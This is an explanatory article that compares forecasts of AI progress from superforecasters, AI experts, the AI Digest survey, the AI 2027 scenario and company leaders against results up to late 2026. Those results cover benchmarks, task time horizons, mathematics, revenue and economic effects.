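Benjamin Todd, a writer who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

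| Measure | Forecast | Whose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 32% by end of 2026 | Todd, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 | Todd, well above average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 | most forecasters | reached in April 2026 |
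| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | most forecasters | 5.7% |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

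His doubt about the faster trend was reasonable at the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that, among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI's 50% time horizon was about four minutes in March 2024, so some of the acceleration that followed may have come from progress through this easier range. But the faster trend continued well past 30 minutes, and people who had expected it to continue were right.

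Even specialists who adjusted for the faster trend were too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The best measured model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

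In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this hadn't happened. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days, but not dramatically so. AI passed eight hours roughly half a year after August.

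### The mathematics forecast

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' late 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The median a year earlier was about 2050, so researchers had, if anything, become slightly more doubtful.

OpenAI's *the work now within reach* reports that in September 2026 one of the company's internal models produced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The median researcher had expected to wait about 30 years for a solution, but OpenAI announced one after 21 months.

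Someone with a median of 30 years would still give a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months, if the chance were the same every year. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having genuinely new ideas. The median LEAP expert did somewhat better, giving a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2030.

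Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was almost the only prominent person to predict the progress. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

Researchers have done better on broader sets of milestones. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those forecasts with progress up to 2023 and judged them neither too early nor too late overall. The researchers' error on mathematics is good evidence that they misjudged an important ability, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are always decades too late.

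### The AI Digest survey

The people who answered AI Digest's survey were much more bullish than most, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped score their forecasts after 2025 ended.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
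| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cyber security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

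The benchmark forecasts were good, except for Cybench. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting value. The companies were already earning $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, but even tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast included answers given after OpenAI announced, while the survey was still open, that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score was already higher than earlier respondents expected for the *end* of 2025. Knowing it gave later respondents a far better starting point, and they raised the group's median.

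FrontierMath also allows a rare comparison between this group and the LEAP panel. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest's forecasters expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. AI passed 32% before the end of 2025, so most of the panel expected that score at least a year too late, even though its members had seen several more months of progress than AI Digest's forecasters.

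### Superforecasters and experts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. The institute analyses these in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the 38 concern tests of AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
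|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts. The four results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and did better on every test. If the results amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

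The superforecasters weren't too cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, they were almost exactly as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy a lot but still didn't beat that rule.

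Metaculus users have made similar mistakes about AI. Open Philanthropy found that they underestimated progress on benchmarks in a tournament that offered cash prizes.

### How far reality lags behind AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included many specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, its lead writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded the ones for 2025 by estimating how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

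The single number hides large differences:

- *Coding benchmarks* were well behind. The scenario had SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.
- *Revenue* was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. It later pulled much further ahead. The scenario's largest company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.
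- *OpenAI's valuation* reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- *Time horizons* moved at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The lower figure uses the graph that the group originally published, which contained an error, and the higher one uses a trajectory from its model.

The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but they think this is a worse indicator. Nobody else has graded the predictions in the same detail.

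A slower pace delays the scenario's later events by less than people might expect. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect somewhat later dates than this simple arithmetic gives, because computing power and staff numbers will probably grow more slowly.

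Todd points out that *AI 2027* described the most likely path, not the median one, so progress could be slower than the scenario without being slower than its writers' median forecasts.

### Company leaders' dated claims

Most of the leaders' dates are still in the future, but at least four claims have come due.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | around end of 2025 | missed |
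| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce | end of 2025 | missed, though partly true by mid-2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | missed |
| Altman, October 2025 | intern-level AI research assistant "plausible" | September 2026 | met, by OpenAI's own measurements |

Musk's claim is the easiest to judge, because his newest forecast is for the end of 2027 or 2028, which implies that he doesn't think the earlier claim came true. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, also counts it as missed (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

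*Amodei's claim* also counts as missed on that site. He had given it three to six months. Todd's rule would have given him until September 2026, but nobody measures what share of the world's code AI writes, so it is hard to tell whether the claim came true late. Anthropic told investors in October that its models write a large and growing share of the company's code, but gave no percentage.

*Altman's claim about agents* came true late, at least inside his own company. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. That fits Todd's rule well, though an AI laboratory is probably the easiest workplace for agents to join. Altman also said "may", which he could have said even if he thought the chance was only 30%.

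The leaders did best on the research-intern goal. In an October 2025 livestream quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), Altman called an intern-level research assistant "plausible" by September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had one.

But OpenAI chose the goal, did the work, defined what counts as an intern and judged the result. Its definition allows for human direction, and its agents needed a lot of it. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. It is fair to say OpenAI met its goal, but a wide range of results would have qualified.

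Of the four claims, one came true on time, one came true late and two missed. That is a poor record, though the errors vary in size. Altman's claim about agents was perhaps half a year too early, while Musk's was at least a year too early and possibly much more.

### How the scoring can mislead

Todd scored several forecasts two months before their deadline, which can make a group's forecasts look slower than they were. By October 2026 he could tell that a forecast for December was too slow if AI had already passed it, but he couldn't yet tell if one was too fast. If ten forecasts were wrong, five in each direction, someone who scored them early might find only the five that were too slow.

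Todd's own forecast, for example, was that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. That now looks too high, but it couldn't count as a clear miss in October. Epoch AI waited until the year was over and found errors in both directions. But early scoring can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, or the results of the 2022 tournament.

People also choose which predictions to score. Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he now thinks the article underestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the extreme ones. By early September, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. That was an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, predicted by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who doesn't run an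 AI company. That record is weak evidence of how often company leaders are right when they make quieter claims.

### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Forecasters need questions with clear answers, and AI is best at tasks that have clear answers. Cotra ran into this problem with ten forecasts she made in January 2026. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about 20%.

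By mid-August AI had got a perfect score in that year's Mathematical Olympiad, beaten a Pokémon game and found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. But nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and AI clearly could not organise a wedding for 100. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra estimates that progress was 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She cautions that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

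METR found a similar divide when it added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

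*AI 2027* looks much less accurate when compared with results on real work. Naam calculates that the original scenario implies an 80% time horizon 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its researchers' own tasks, and 114 times as long as Google's. Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, but bringing either ratio near 1 would take an implausible number of them.

### Economic effects

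Slower forecasts have done better on the wider economy. Todd expected most of it to continue "pretty much as normal for a while", and he finds no large effect of AI on GDP or employment so far. Geoffrey Hinton made the clearest mistake among the faster forecasts. In 2016 he advised people to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to figures cited in AI Forecast Ledger.

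This doesn't help much in choosing between the groups, because most forecasters agreed that the effects would be small by now. The more dramatic predictions aren't due yet either. Amodei, for example, warned of 10–20% unemployment within five years of 2025.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming *impressive* as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but *useful* only as fast as people who expect it later predict. Most of the results above fit this view. Revenue is a serious exception, because customers have paid for AI much sooner than even the bullish AI Digest forecasters predicted. Still, a company's revenue can grow very fast while remaining too small to show up in national statistics.

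### From short-range accuracy to arrival dates

Someone can forecast next year's benchmarks well and still be wrong about AGI by decades. People who expected AGI early and people who expected it late did about equally well on AI Digest's benchmark questions. The disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, illustrates why. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil argued that it was several decades away. They disagreed less about how fast benchmark scores would rise than about how well those scores measure progress towards AGI.

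Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Its question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists should be more informative, since superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

The scorecards give some reason to adjust both sides' dates, but don't show by how much. If events come up to a year later than leaders predict, as Todd's rule suggests for six-month claims, Hassabis's range of late 2028 to late 2029 becomes late 2028 to late 2030. If the delay is instead proportional, with events taking up to three times as long as leaders predict, the range extends to late 2035.

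The same kind of correction moves the LEAP experts' date earlier. Most forecasters expected a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. It arrived in April, in about half the expected time if they made the forecast in summer 2025. Halving the experts' 24-year wait for AGI would move their median from 2050 to 2038, three years after the late end of Hassabis's stretched range. But nobody has tested either correction on a forecast that runs for decades, and the LEAP experts' date depends mostly on occupations that these scorecards hardly cover.
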